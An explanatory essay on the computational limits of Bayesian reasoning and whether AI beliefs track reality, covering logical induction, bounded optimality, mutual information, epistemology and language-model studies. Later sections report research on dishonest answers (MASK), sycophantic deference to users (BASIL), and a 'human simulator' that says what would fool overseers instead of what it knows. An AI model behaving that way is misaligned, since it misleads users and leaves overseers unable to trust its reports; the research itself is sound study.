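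Calculating a probability in a Bayesian network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a list of requirements such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 40 is on". A network can represent the puzzle by setting each switch with a fair coin and including one more variable, which is true if the settings meet every requirement. The probability that this variable is true is the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so it is above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A machine that could always calculate this probability quickly could also tell quickly whether any such puzzle had a solution. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the network, although some kinds of network are much easier.

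Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard when the machine has to take evidence into account. This holds for any fixed margin of error smaller than 0.5 that the machine must guarantee. A margin of 0.5 takes no computation, because the machine can always answer 0.5. The difficulty comes from unlikely evidence. A program can estimate many probabilities by running a simulation thousands of times and counting the results. To estimate Cr(H | E) this way, it can count only the runs in which E happened, and if E is "the switches solve the puzzle", there may be none.

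Both theorems concern the worst case, so a machine may still do well on all the problems it meets. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from CNRS, the French national research organization, concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem, for instance with sampling and rules of thumb.

Solomonoff's prior is even harder to calculate, because no amount of time would be enough to do it exactly. A machine would have to determine which programs will eventually print the digits seen so far and which will run forever without printing them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer such questions for all programs.

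A real machine is also part of the world it reasons about, so a complete description of that world would have to include the machine's own memory, where the machine would have to store the description. Solomonoff's predictor considers only worlds that a program could compute, and no program can compute the predictor itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains it. Beliefs about oneself can also be paradoxical, as with the sentence "This machine's credence in this sentence is below 0.5." If the credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true, and if it is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false.

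### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical induction criterion, a weaker version of the Dutch book test. In the original test, a bookmaker can beat a believer just by knowing a theorem that she doesn't. The weaker test requires only that no bookmaker whose calculations are reasonably quick can beat her.

The criterion treats credences as prices in a daily market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents on day n represents a credence of 0.5 that day. A slow but reliable process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes new theorems over time. Each trader is a program that calculates how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at the day's prices. The time it takes to produce its strategy may grow as a power of n, such as n² or n³, but not as fast as 2ⁿ.

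A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" here covers every assignment of truth and falsehood that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader can exploit her prices. If a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents forever, a trader could buy one share of each every day and gain 20 cents a day without knowing which is true. A market that meets the criterion therefore has to correct those prices.

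The criterion leads to a sensible credence about distant digits of π, where coherence allowed none. Suppose that on each day n the market prices a new statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the positions of these digits grow extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the price of each new statement were always 15 cents, a trader could sell one share, wait until a proof settled that digit, and then sell another. The waits would be extremely long, but the market never closes. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader pays out $1 on a tenth of its sales and gains 5 cents a share on average. It never has more than one unsettled share, so its risk is limited while its profits keep growing. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price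 of each new statement therefore has to approach 10 cents.

This holds only if the digits are hard to predict. If a quick calculation could identify positions where 7s were more common, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it. The 10-cent price of any one statement is also temporary, because it moves towards $0 or $1 after a proof settles the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. Without this rule, a trader could buy shares in the paradoxical sentence below 50 cents and sell them at any other price. It would trade at every price, so no price could be stable. If its orders are continuous, there must be a price between one at which it buys and one at which it sells where it does neither.

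Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It goes through a list of all possible traders, limits each one's budget, and combines them into a single firm in which traders further down the list count for less. Each day, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. They prove that the credences of any reasoner that meets the criterion converge over time and are coherent in the limit.

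Such a reasoner also learns patterns before she can prove them. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, though no general proof of this exists. After enough experience, she will be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even though running the program on that input may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

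"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm is still impractical. The algorithm is extremely slow, and its guarantees concern what happens eventually, so its credences could be absurd for any finite length of time. No program can calculate a limit on how long that might last. If one could, it could also tell whether any arithmetical statement was provable by checking whether the algorithm's credence in it was close enough to 1 by then, and no program can do that for every such statement. The algorithm also can't focus on the particular question someone needs answered.

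### The best program for a given machine

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead asked which of the programs a given machine can run would do best. If V(p, M, E) is the expected score of program p on machine M in environment E, then p is bounded-optimal when no other program that M can run has a higher V. Their example was an automated mail sorter, which has only limited time to read each address.

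This definition avoids a regress. A reasoner who tries to work out how long to think about a problem spends time on that question too, and could then ask how long to spend on it, and so on. Russell and Subramanian leave comparing programs to the designer, so the machine only has to run the program. But the best program may be very hard to find, and a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. They therefore also defined a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine.

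The best program a machine can run may break the rules of probability. Suppose a small controller is asked two questions each day, first how likely it is that the pump is working, and then how likely it is that the pump is working and the valve is open. The pump works on 90% of days and the valve is open on 50%, independently of each other. Before each answer, the controller has time to read one sensor, which is always accurate, and it can't store anything between questions. We grade each answer by its Brier penalty.

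For the first question, it should read the pump sensor and answer 1 or 0, which earns no penalty. For the second, it should read the valve sensor and answer 0 if the valve is shut or 0.9 if it is open. When the valve is open, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The valve is open half the time, so the average penalty is 0.045. Reading the pump sensor instead would give an average penalty of 0.225.

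On one day in 20, the pump has failed and the valve is open. The controller then has a credence of 0 in "the pump is working" and 0.9 in "the pump is working and the valve is open", an extreme case of the conjunction fallacy. The best program that avoids the fallacy on the same machine answers 0.75 instead of 0 to the first question when the pump has failed, and 0.75 instead of 0.9 to the second when the valve is open. But its average penalty for the two answers together is 0.1125, two and a half times the original program's 0.045. If the controller could store the first reading, it could answer both questions perfectly, so the fault is in the hardware, and the original program does as well as that hardware allows. A language model that answers related questions in separate conversations is in a similar position, because it doesn't have access to its earlier answers.

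In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the same idea to people under the name resource-rational analysis. They rate a way of thinking by the expected value of its results minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes. This could explain anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. Suppose a first guess is 16 too low, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and each adds a penalty equal to an error of 1.5. The total of error and penalty is 16 with no adjustments, 9.5 with one, 7 with two, 6.5 with three and 7 with four. A sensible person therefore stops after three, with an answer that is still 2 too low.

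The philosopher David Thorstad defends anchoring along these lines in his book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, the subject of a symposium in Syndicate. He wants to show that many apparent biases are rational for limited creatures, without concluding that people are rarely irrational. But a theorist who sees a mistake first and then decides how much effort avoiding it would have taken can excuse almost any mistake. It is hard to excuse Gigerenzer's gynaecologists who answered "80% to 90%" to the mammogram problem this way, since most of the group could use the right method after one training session. For a machine, the excuse is easier to check, because processor time and memory have known prices.

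### When one bad belief can't be changed

In *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Daoust describes a reasoner called Anna who can't correct one of her beliefs. She knows that an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, but she can't lower her credence in it below 0.8. She can choose her credence that it won't happen. Coherence requires 0.2, but the evidence supports 0.4. Her expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.56 if she chooses 0.2 and 0.52 if she chooses 0.4, so she does better to be incoherent.

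This is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues. Some coherent pairs, such as 0.7 and 0.3, are more accurate than 0.8 and 0.4 whatever happens. But Anna can't adopt a credence of 0.7, and the theorem doesn't imply that a believer can adopt the better credences.

It is hard to imagine a person who knows that the chance is 0.6 but can't stop believing 0.8, and one could argue that her real credence is 0.6. Machines, however, are often stuck with estimates that people know are wrong. Suppose a hospital's staff can't retrain a program that overestimates the chance of a disease. If they build a second program to estimate the chance that the patient doesn't have the disease, they should make it accurate, even though the two estimates would then be incoherent, adding up to more than 1. A defender of coherence could reply that the requirement covers only credences a believer can revise.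 Daoust considers this reply and objects that it changes the requirement philosophers have been arguing about. Either way, an engineer who finds two incoherent estimates can't assume that making them coherent will improve them.

### Whether the ideal is still useful

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that the perfect Bayesian is a poor guide to how real minds work. He objects to letting this ideal shape how we think about less capable reasoners, not to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary AI, which consists only of a gigantic table. If the table listed the best action for every sequence of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would act perfectly, but studying it would teach us little about intelligence because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks the same is true of a reasoner who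 uses Solomonoff's method, because simulating every possible universe is nothing like thinking.

Ngo adds that people would reason badly if they imitated the ideal literally. A perfect Bayesian considers every hypothesis, however far-fetched. She gains nothing by going back over old evidence, because she has already drawn every conclusion from it. She also doesn't need to make predictions in advance, because she can't fool herself afterwards about what she expected. Ngo accepts that base rates, degrees of belief and proper scoring rules are useful, but thinks each would be better justified on its own merits.

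In the comments, one reader likened the ideal to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. A good engine designer should know its equations, the reader argued, even though they won't improve a car engine by themselves. Another pointed out that scientists learn a great deal about finite systems from infinite or perfectly exact ones, for instance in thermodynamics. Ngo replied that he knew of no general rule for telling which idealizations would be useful. He thought people can easily overrate the best mathematics available when no theory has been shown to work, because only proofs look like concrete progress.

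The Carnot comparison fits some problems better than others. Carnot's theory gives the highest possible efficiency, and an engineer can measure her own engine against it. Bayes' theorem gives a similar standard for the mammogram problem, which states the prior and the test's error rates, but not for the chance that crops perished in a drought, because nobody has specified the prior or how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

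The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the ideal in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* One objection to it is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Carr answers that what someone ought to do depends on which circumstances we treat as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. It is also true that, given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Similarly, a reasoner ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. On Carr's view, ideal and everyday standards rank beliefs the same way, but we treat more of our limitations as fixed when we apply everyday standards.

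Carr also argues that only the top of this ranking is free of arbitrary choices. Below it, somebody has to decide which limitations count, and the rules for limited reasoners are partly conventions. For example, most people would call it irrational to jump straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is a sum of four squares, even though that inference can't lead from truth to falsehood. Carr's explanation, which draws on work by Sinan Dogramaci, is that people need to be able to trust one another's conclusions, so they agree on a short list of inferences they can all manage, though a different list might have worked just as well.

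This explains how the ideal can apply to people who can't meet it, but doesn't help much in comparing two imperfect machines. Carr discusses the economist Amartya Sen's objection that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. She concedes that the ideal rules determine only the top of the ranking, not the order below it. With machines, though, someone can choose the limitations explicitly. If a buyer specifies the processor, the memory, the deadline, the kind of task and how to score it, bounded optimality gives a definite ranking of the programs.

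### The ideal as a design target

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system intended to come closer to the ideal by explaining the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those with higher posteriors. Because no machine could list every theory, they suggested training a neural network to generate each one with a probability close to its posterior. The system should then stay uncertain when several theories fit the data, whereas a system trained to please people might confidently choose one. It could also block actions by other AI systems if it estimated that the chance of harm was too high.

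Bengio launched a nonprofit organization, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby imply that no network can quickly approximate every posterior if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists expect. The plan therefore depends on the important questions being easier than the worst case. It would also be hard to tell how good the approximations were, because the exact posteriors wouldn't be available for comparison.

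Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge that making language models themselves Bayesian is still infeasible in realistic systems. They mean models that maintain a posterior over their own parameters, which is a different task from weighing theories but also takes a great deal of computation. They argue for leaving the language models as they are and applying Bayesian principles to the program that directs them, which decides which model or tool to consult, when to stop, and when to ask a person.

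In one of their examples, the controller has to judge whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It starts with a prior and treats each model's message as evidence. Let r(y) be its credence in outcome y, where y is "pass" or "fail", and let p(z | y) be how often the model sends message z when the outcome is y. The update is

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × p(z | y)^α

where ∝ means that the controller rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. A smaller α weakens the evidence, much as Grünwald and van Ommen's learning rate did.

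Suppose the prior is 0.5, and a reviewing model returns "looks fine" for about 80% of the code that will pass and 40% of the code that will fail. One such message doubles the odds and raises the credence in "pass" to 0.67. If releasing faulty code costs $30 and running the tests costs $2, testing is worth it when $30 times the chance of failure is more than $2, so when the credence in "pass" is below about 0.93. If the controller asks the same model four times, gets "looks fine" each time and treats the answers as independent, its odds rise to 16 to 1 and its credence to 0.94. It then releases the code untested, though the four answers may carry no more evidence than one. With α = 0.25 for each message, its credence would stay at 0.67 and it would run the tests.

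Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns and a research agenda, not a finished system. They acknowledge there is little evidence that directing agents through written prompts, today's usual method, works worse because it lacks explicit probabilities. They expect the Bayesian approach to matter more when tasks are long and mistakes have serious consequences, and they call for benchmarks to test this, including cases where sources repeat one another's errors.

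A controller of this kind avoids most of the computational difficulty by keeping its list of hypotheses short. In another of their examples, the controller considers three possible causes of a system failure: a memory leak, a timing conflict between processes, and a change in an outside service. Conditioning on three hypotheses takes almost no time. But if the real cause is an expired security certificate, the controller can still become confident in one of the three, as the reasoner with two hypotheses did about her fair coin. Papamarkou and colleagues want the controller to keep comparing its probabilities with actual outcomes, and to weaken its updates or call in a person when they no longer match.

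## What it means for a belief to correlate with reality

Comparing a machine's probabilities with what happens is a way to check whether its beliefs correlate with reality. In *What Is Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains this correlation with the example of untied shoelaces. Sunlight bounces off the laces into your eyes, your retinas send signals to your brain, and you come to believe that your laces are untied. If they had been tied, the light would have been different, and so would your belief. On this account, evidence is an event that is causally linked to what you want to know about and would turn out differently if that thing were different. Many causal links don't meet this condition. For example, a machine that beeps when you enter the winning lottery numbers doesn't help you identify them if it also beeps when you enter losing ones.

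Such links can form a chain. Light reflected from the laces hardly changes a rock, but it leaves a picture on photographic film, and that picture is then evidence about the laces too. Your belief about the laces is also evidence if your eyes and brain work properly, and so is what you tell a friend on the phone. A language model usually comes late in a chain like this because most of its information about the world comes from things people wrote.

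### Measuring the link in bits

Yudkowsky also gives a technical version of the condition, that evidence must have mutual information with its target. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To calculate it, we first need a measure of uncertainty, called entropy. If X has several possible values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = the sum, over all values x, of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

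A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, their joint entropy is just the sum of the two, and the mutual information is 0.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each morning a machine believes either "rain" or "no rain" and is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the belief. There are four combinations of belief and weather. The two in which the machine is right have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two in which it is wrong have a probability of 0.05 each. The joint entropy is therefore

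2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.47

and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47, or about 0.53 bits. A machine that was always right would have 1 bit.

A machine that is wrong 90% of the time also carries 0.53 bits, because its four combinations have the same probabilities in a different order, which leaves the sum unchanged. Anyone who knew its record could be right 90% of the time by believing the opposite. A machine can also be accurate without its beliefs correlating with reality. In a place where it rains on one day in ten, a machine that always believes "no rain" is right 90% of the time but carries no information about the weather.

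| Share of days with rain | The machine's belief | How often it is right | Information about the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Usually right | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | Usually wrong | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | Always "no rain" | 90% | 0 bits |

Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the world from a machine's beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. It also describes a set of cases as a whole, so it can't be used to determine whether the machine is right in any one of them.

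If a machine learns about the weather only through a sensor, its belief can't have more mutual information with the weather than the sensor's readings do. This is a case of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Processing the readings can preserve their information about the weather or make it easier to use, but can't add any.

### Whether every mind that finds the truth is Bayesian

In another essay on Read the Sequences, *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky makes the much bolder claim that any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian". Suppose a mind starts with no mutual information about some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits. Gaining those bits without evidence would break the second law of thermodynamics, so the mind must have encountered some evidence in between. Yudkowsky holds that Bayesian evidence and mutual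 information are the same thing, so the mind must also have moved in the direction Bayes' theorem requires, at least some of the time.

Yudkowsky defends the physical premise in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. The second law forbids a machine that does nothing except turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon who could get around the law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. In Yudkowsky's example, some water is in one of four equally likely states, which is 2 bits of entropy, and the demon's memory also has 2 bits. If the memory matches the water exactly, their mutual information is 2 bits and their joint entropy is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The demon can then use what it knows to put the water into a single state. The water's entropy falls to 0 and the memory's stays at 2, so the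 total is still 2 bits.

If the memory had not matched the water, the total would have started at 4 bits, and putting the water into a single state would have reduced it to 2. The laws of physics don't allow the total to shrink like that. So a demon that acquired accurate beliefs about molecules by blind faith could make ice and electricity out of warm water.

Part of this argument is sound. A mind that starts out unconnected to something can come to match it reliably only by interacting with it or with something connected to it. The data-processing inequality supports the same conclusion without relying on physics. A language model with no access to news can't know how a coin landed after its training ended, however intelligent it is.

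The claim about energy is less secure. Leo Szilard, who analysed Maxwell's demon in 1929, thought that measuring a molecule had to use energy. Schumacher recounts in *Demonic Heat Engines* that Charles Bennett and Wojciech Zurek later pointed out that acquiring information need not be irreversible. Bennett held that the demon must expend energy when it erases its memory to make room for the next measurement. Yudkowsky regards the difference as one of wording, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* treats it as an open question whether any computation must, in principle, dissipate energy. The usual estimate for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule would be enough to erase some 300 billion billion bits, so we can infer almost nothing from this requirement about how a mind has to work.

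The argument's weakest step is the one from information to Bayes. Suppose someone fills 1,024 notebooks with forecasts for the next ten days, one for each possible sequence of rain and no rain, and throws out every notebook that turns out wrong. After ten days she has one notebook left, and it matches the weather perfectly, though nothing in it ever weighed any evidence. Natural selection can give an animal sound instincts in a similar way. Yudkowsky could reply that conditioning eliminates refuted hypotheses just as she throws out refuted notebooks, and he does allow that the Bayesian structure may be visible only in the surrounding process. But then the conclusion is only that some process, somewhere and at some time, was affected by the facts, and that process need not have been in the mind that holds the belief.

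A machine's beliefs can also come to correlate with reality through copying or built-in knowledge. A computer that copies an almanac gains thousands of bits of information about the tides without comparing any hypotheses. A delivery robot that leaves the factory with a street map in its memory has mutual information with the city from the start, so it was never the ignorant mind that the argument starts from. Photographic film also gains mutual information with whatever is in front of the camera. If film counts as vaguely Bayesian, then being vaguely Bayesian is too weak a standard for reasoning.

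The mammogram problem shows how weak a requirement correlation is. After a positive result, one doctor conditions correctly and says the chance of cancer is 9%, while another neglects the base rate and says 85%. Each doctor would give a different answer after a negative result, so anyone who heard either doctor's answer could work out what the test had shown. Their answers therefore carry the same information about cancer, about 0.026 bits. Both doctors also moved their estimates in the right direction. The thermodynamic argument gives no reason to prefer the first doctor, so it can't support the formal standard, under which only the first doctor's answer is correct.

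Yudkowsky explicitly leaves out the discovery of logical truths. A theorem could not have been false, so its entropy is 0 and nobody can have mutual information with it. Yet a machine that proves the theorem has learned something. Yudkowsky also says that knowing a form of thinking is Bayesian doesn't help much without knowing how it is Bayesian.

### Causes, reliability, tracking and success

Philosophers who study knowledge have looked for stronger links between belief and fact. Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is a good test of such links. A woman glances at a station clock at three o'clock and believes that it is three, unaware that the clock stopped at three yesterday. Her belief is true and reasonable, but the hands would have been in the same place at any other time, so they carry no information about the time.

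Fred Dretske argued in 1981 that a signal carries the information that it is raining only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability of rain is 1. The stopped clock fails this strict test, and so does the machine that is right 90% of the time, even though its output carries 0.53 bits about the weather. One reason for such strictness is that errors build up along a chain. If ten people pass on a yes-or-no message and each gets it wrong 10% of the time, the last version is right only about 55% of the time. Language models learn from long chains of fallible writers, so they would rarely pass Dretske's test if we took it literally, and neither would most people. Dretske answered that we can ignore possibilities that aren't relevant in the circumstances, but it is hard to say which those are.

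In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows a fact only if their belief in it has the right causal connection to the fact. The fact may cause the belief, or the two may have a common cause, as when clouds lead both to a forecast and to tomorrow's rain. The time of day did not cause the woman's belief about it, so she doesn't know the time. A language model's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia does have a causal connection to the fact, because Parliament chose the Canberra area in 1908, people wrote about it, and developers trained the model on what they wrote.

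A belief can be caused by the fact it describes and still be true by luck. Goldman later discussed a driver in a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. The driver happens to look at the one real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn caused his belief, but he would have believed the same about any of the fakes. A model asked for the birth dates of a hundred obscure poets can be in the same position. It may give one date it has read and make up the other ninety-nine with equal confidence.

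In 1979 Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Critics have objected that any belief can be attributed to many processes, which may differ in reliability. For example, someone reading a broken clock is using a process that is reliable for clocks in general but not for that clock. Similarly, a model may be reliable at answering questions in general, or questions about capitals, but not questions about obscure poets, so a single accuracy score doesn't settle how far to trust a particular answer.

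Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that knowledge requires a belief to track the facts. This means that if the proposition had been false, the person would not have believed it by the same method, and if it had been true in slightly different circumstances, she still would have. The woman at the station fails this test, because at five past three she would still have believed that it was three. The model's belief that Canberra is the capital passes, because if Parliament had kept to its original choice, a town called Dalgety, the books would name Dalgety and so would the model. But if the government had moved the capital last week, a model without access to news would still answer "Canberra", so on recent events it fails as the woman does, and is right only as long as nothing has changed.

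By Nozick's tracking test, someone can know that astronauts landed on the Moon, because without a landing she would probably never have heard of one. But she can't know that there was no perfect hoax, because she would have believed the same thing if there had been one. This is odd, because the landing implies that there was no hoax. Nozick accepted this result, but many philosophers have found it unacceptable.

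Frank Ramsey had explained true belief in terms of action in 1927. He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, so the chicken's "belief" is that they are poisonous. More generally, on his view, a belief is true if actions based on it would get the believer what she wants. The woman at the station has a true belief by this standard, since she catches her train. Ramsey's idea explains what it means for her belief to be true, but doesn't rule out that she was lucky.

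By this standard, whether a machine's belief matches reality depends on what counts as success. If a program that writes software believes a function returns a number when it returns a list, the software will crash. But a chatbot trained to please people can succeed as well with a false answer they like as with a true one.

### When the link runs through people

When a model learns about a fact only from human text, it relies on what people have said about that fact. This usually makes no difference, because people are mostly right about things like capital cities. On subjects where people are often wrong, the model can match what they say instead of what is true.

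*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, for instance about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin and colleagues called these errors imitative falsehoods, because training a model to predict human text can reward them. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They thought that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

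Those models were from 2021, and newer scores on the same test are hard to interpret. According to *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), there is evidence that TruthfulQA's questions have leaked into training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well but may still repeat misconceptions that aren't on the test. A revised version with two choices per question appeared in January 2025, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) is about cleaning up truthfulness tests in which superficial features reveal the correct answer.

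A false answer also doesn't prove that a model has a false belief, since the model may not believe its answer. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* introduced MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios, to distinguish false beliefs from dishonest answers. The paper found that larger models were not necessarily more honest, and warned that reports of growing "truthfulness" confuse honesty with accuracy.

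A user can also weaken the correlation between a model's answers and the facts if the model agrees with her too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If she is right about yes-or-no questions 70% of the time and the model simply repeats her opinion, its answers carry at most about 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer to each question, even if the model could have worked it out by itself. But changing an answer to agree with a user isn't always sycophantic, because her opinion can be evidence.

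In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They asked models for probabilities on questions such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. Then they added that a named third person believed in one of the outcomes, or replaced the name with "I". Both versions report one person's opinion, so if a model shifts further towards that opinion when it is the user's, the extra shift looks like deference. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model for which they reported shifts, moved by an extra 1.16 in log-odds on average, enough to turn 50% into 76%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra shift was about 0.07, enough to turn 50% into just under 52%.

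Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome happened and if it didn't. From these they calculated the posterior required by Bayes' theorem and compared it with the model's stated posterior. Hearing that the user believed in an outcome generally increased the error when the model had already overestimated its probability, and usually reduced the error when the model had underestimated it. The reduction doesn't show that the model reasoned well, because a push in the right direction helps any estimate that is too low.

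The calculated posterior reflects the original evidence but not the user's opinion. If that opinion is also evidence, some of the measured error may be a reasonable response to it. A user might also know more than a stranger about her own negotiation, which would justify part of the extra shift.

To reduce deference, the researchers trained the small Llama model on its own most Bayesian answers. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the model became more easily swayed by other people, as its shift in response to a third person's opinion rose from close to zero to 0.66.

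A harder version of the problem appears in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's prediction takes the theft and the screen into account, but a person watching the camera sees nothing wrong.

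Suppose the developers train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases in which people are sure of the answer. It could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe and say that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the second system a human simulator. If people are right about all the training cases, both systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when people are fooled, which are the cases nobody can label correctly. In Nozick's terms, the human simulator's answers track the picture on the camera instead of the diamond. More agreement with human judges can't reveal this, so someone would have to look for the difference inside the system.

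### Good predictions and the map behind them

Even a model that learns directly from data about the world can predict well without learning how that world works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, but its choices carry no more information than the forecasts of the machine that always predicts "no rain".

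Their main study was about New York taxis. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections in their data. One model learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

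Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated two routes to the same place alike. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, any route open to one is open to the other. A perfect model would score 1 on this test, and the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The problem also showed up when the models had to take detours. When the shortest-route model had a 1% chance at each turn of being forced to take the legal option it ranked lowest, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, completing about half of its trips even when the chance was 75%.

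Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-walk model when they concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and found a faithful map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and in 89% of cases they could also read off where a legal turn would lead. The model also used this map. When they edited its internal position in 200 test cases to put the taxi at a different intersection, it made the right next move from the new location 93% of the time.

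The model sometimes lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and on long, unusual trips the signal for the true position weakens and a signal for a wrong position can override it. Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this by strengthening the correct signal, which raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also repeated the test with two routes to one place. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had placed both taxis at the same intersection. So a model can have a good map and still lose track of its position on it. The original verdict holds for the two models that learned from shortest routes, where the same method could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections.

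In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

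They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models of early 2025. They gave each model a planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, and asked it to supply the rest. Most of the results were poor. But they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether the models would connect the numbers to gravity, not whether they had learned the law. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports a broader test of this kind, in which 517 people did much better than five leading models at exploring small, unfamiliar grid worlds and then answering new questions about how they worked.

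Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the earlier study had presented the data. That study had converted each coordinate into one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how much of the orbit the model could see. When a model saw only the last two positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost exactly. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all Newton's laws require. A model that saw the last 100 positions represented the force less precisely. Its activity instead matched the dimensions of the ellipse, the shape Johannes Kepler had used to describe orbits before Newton.

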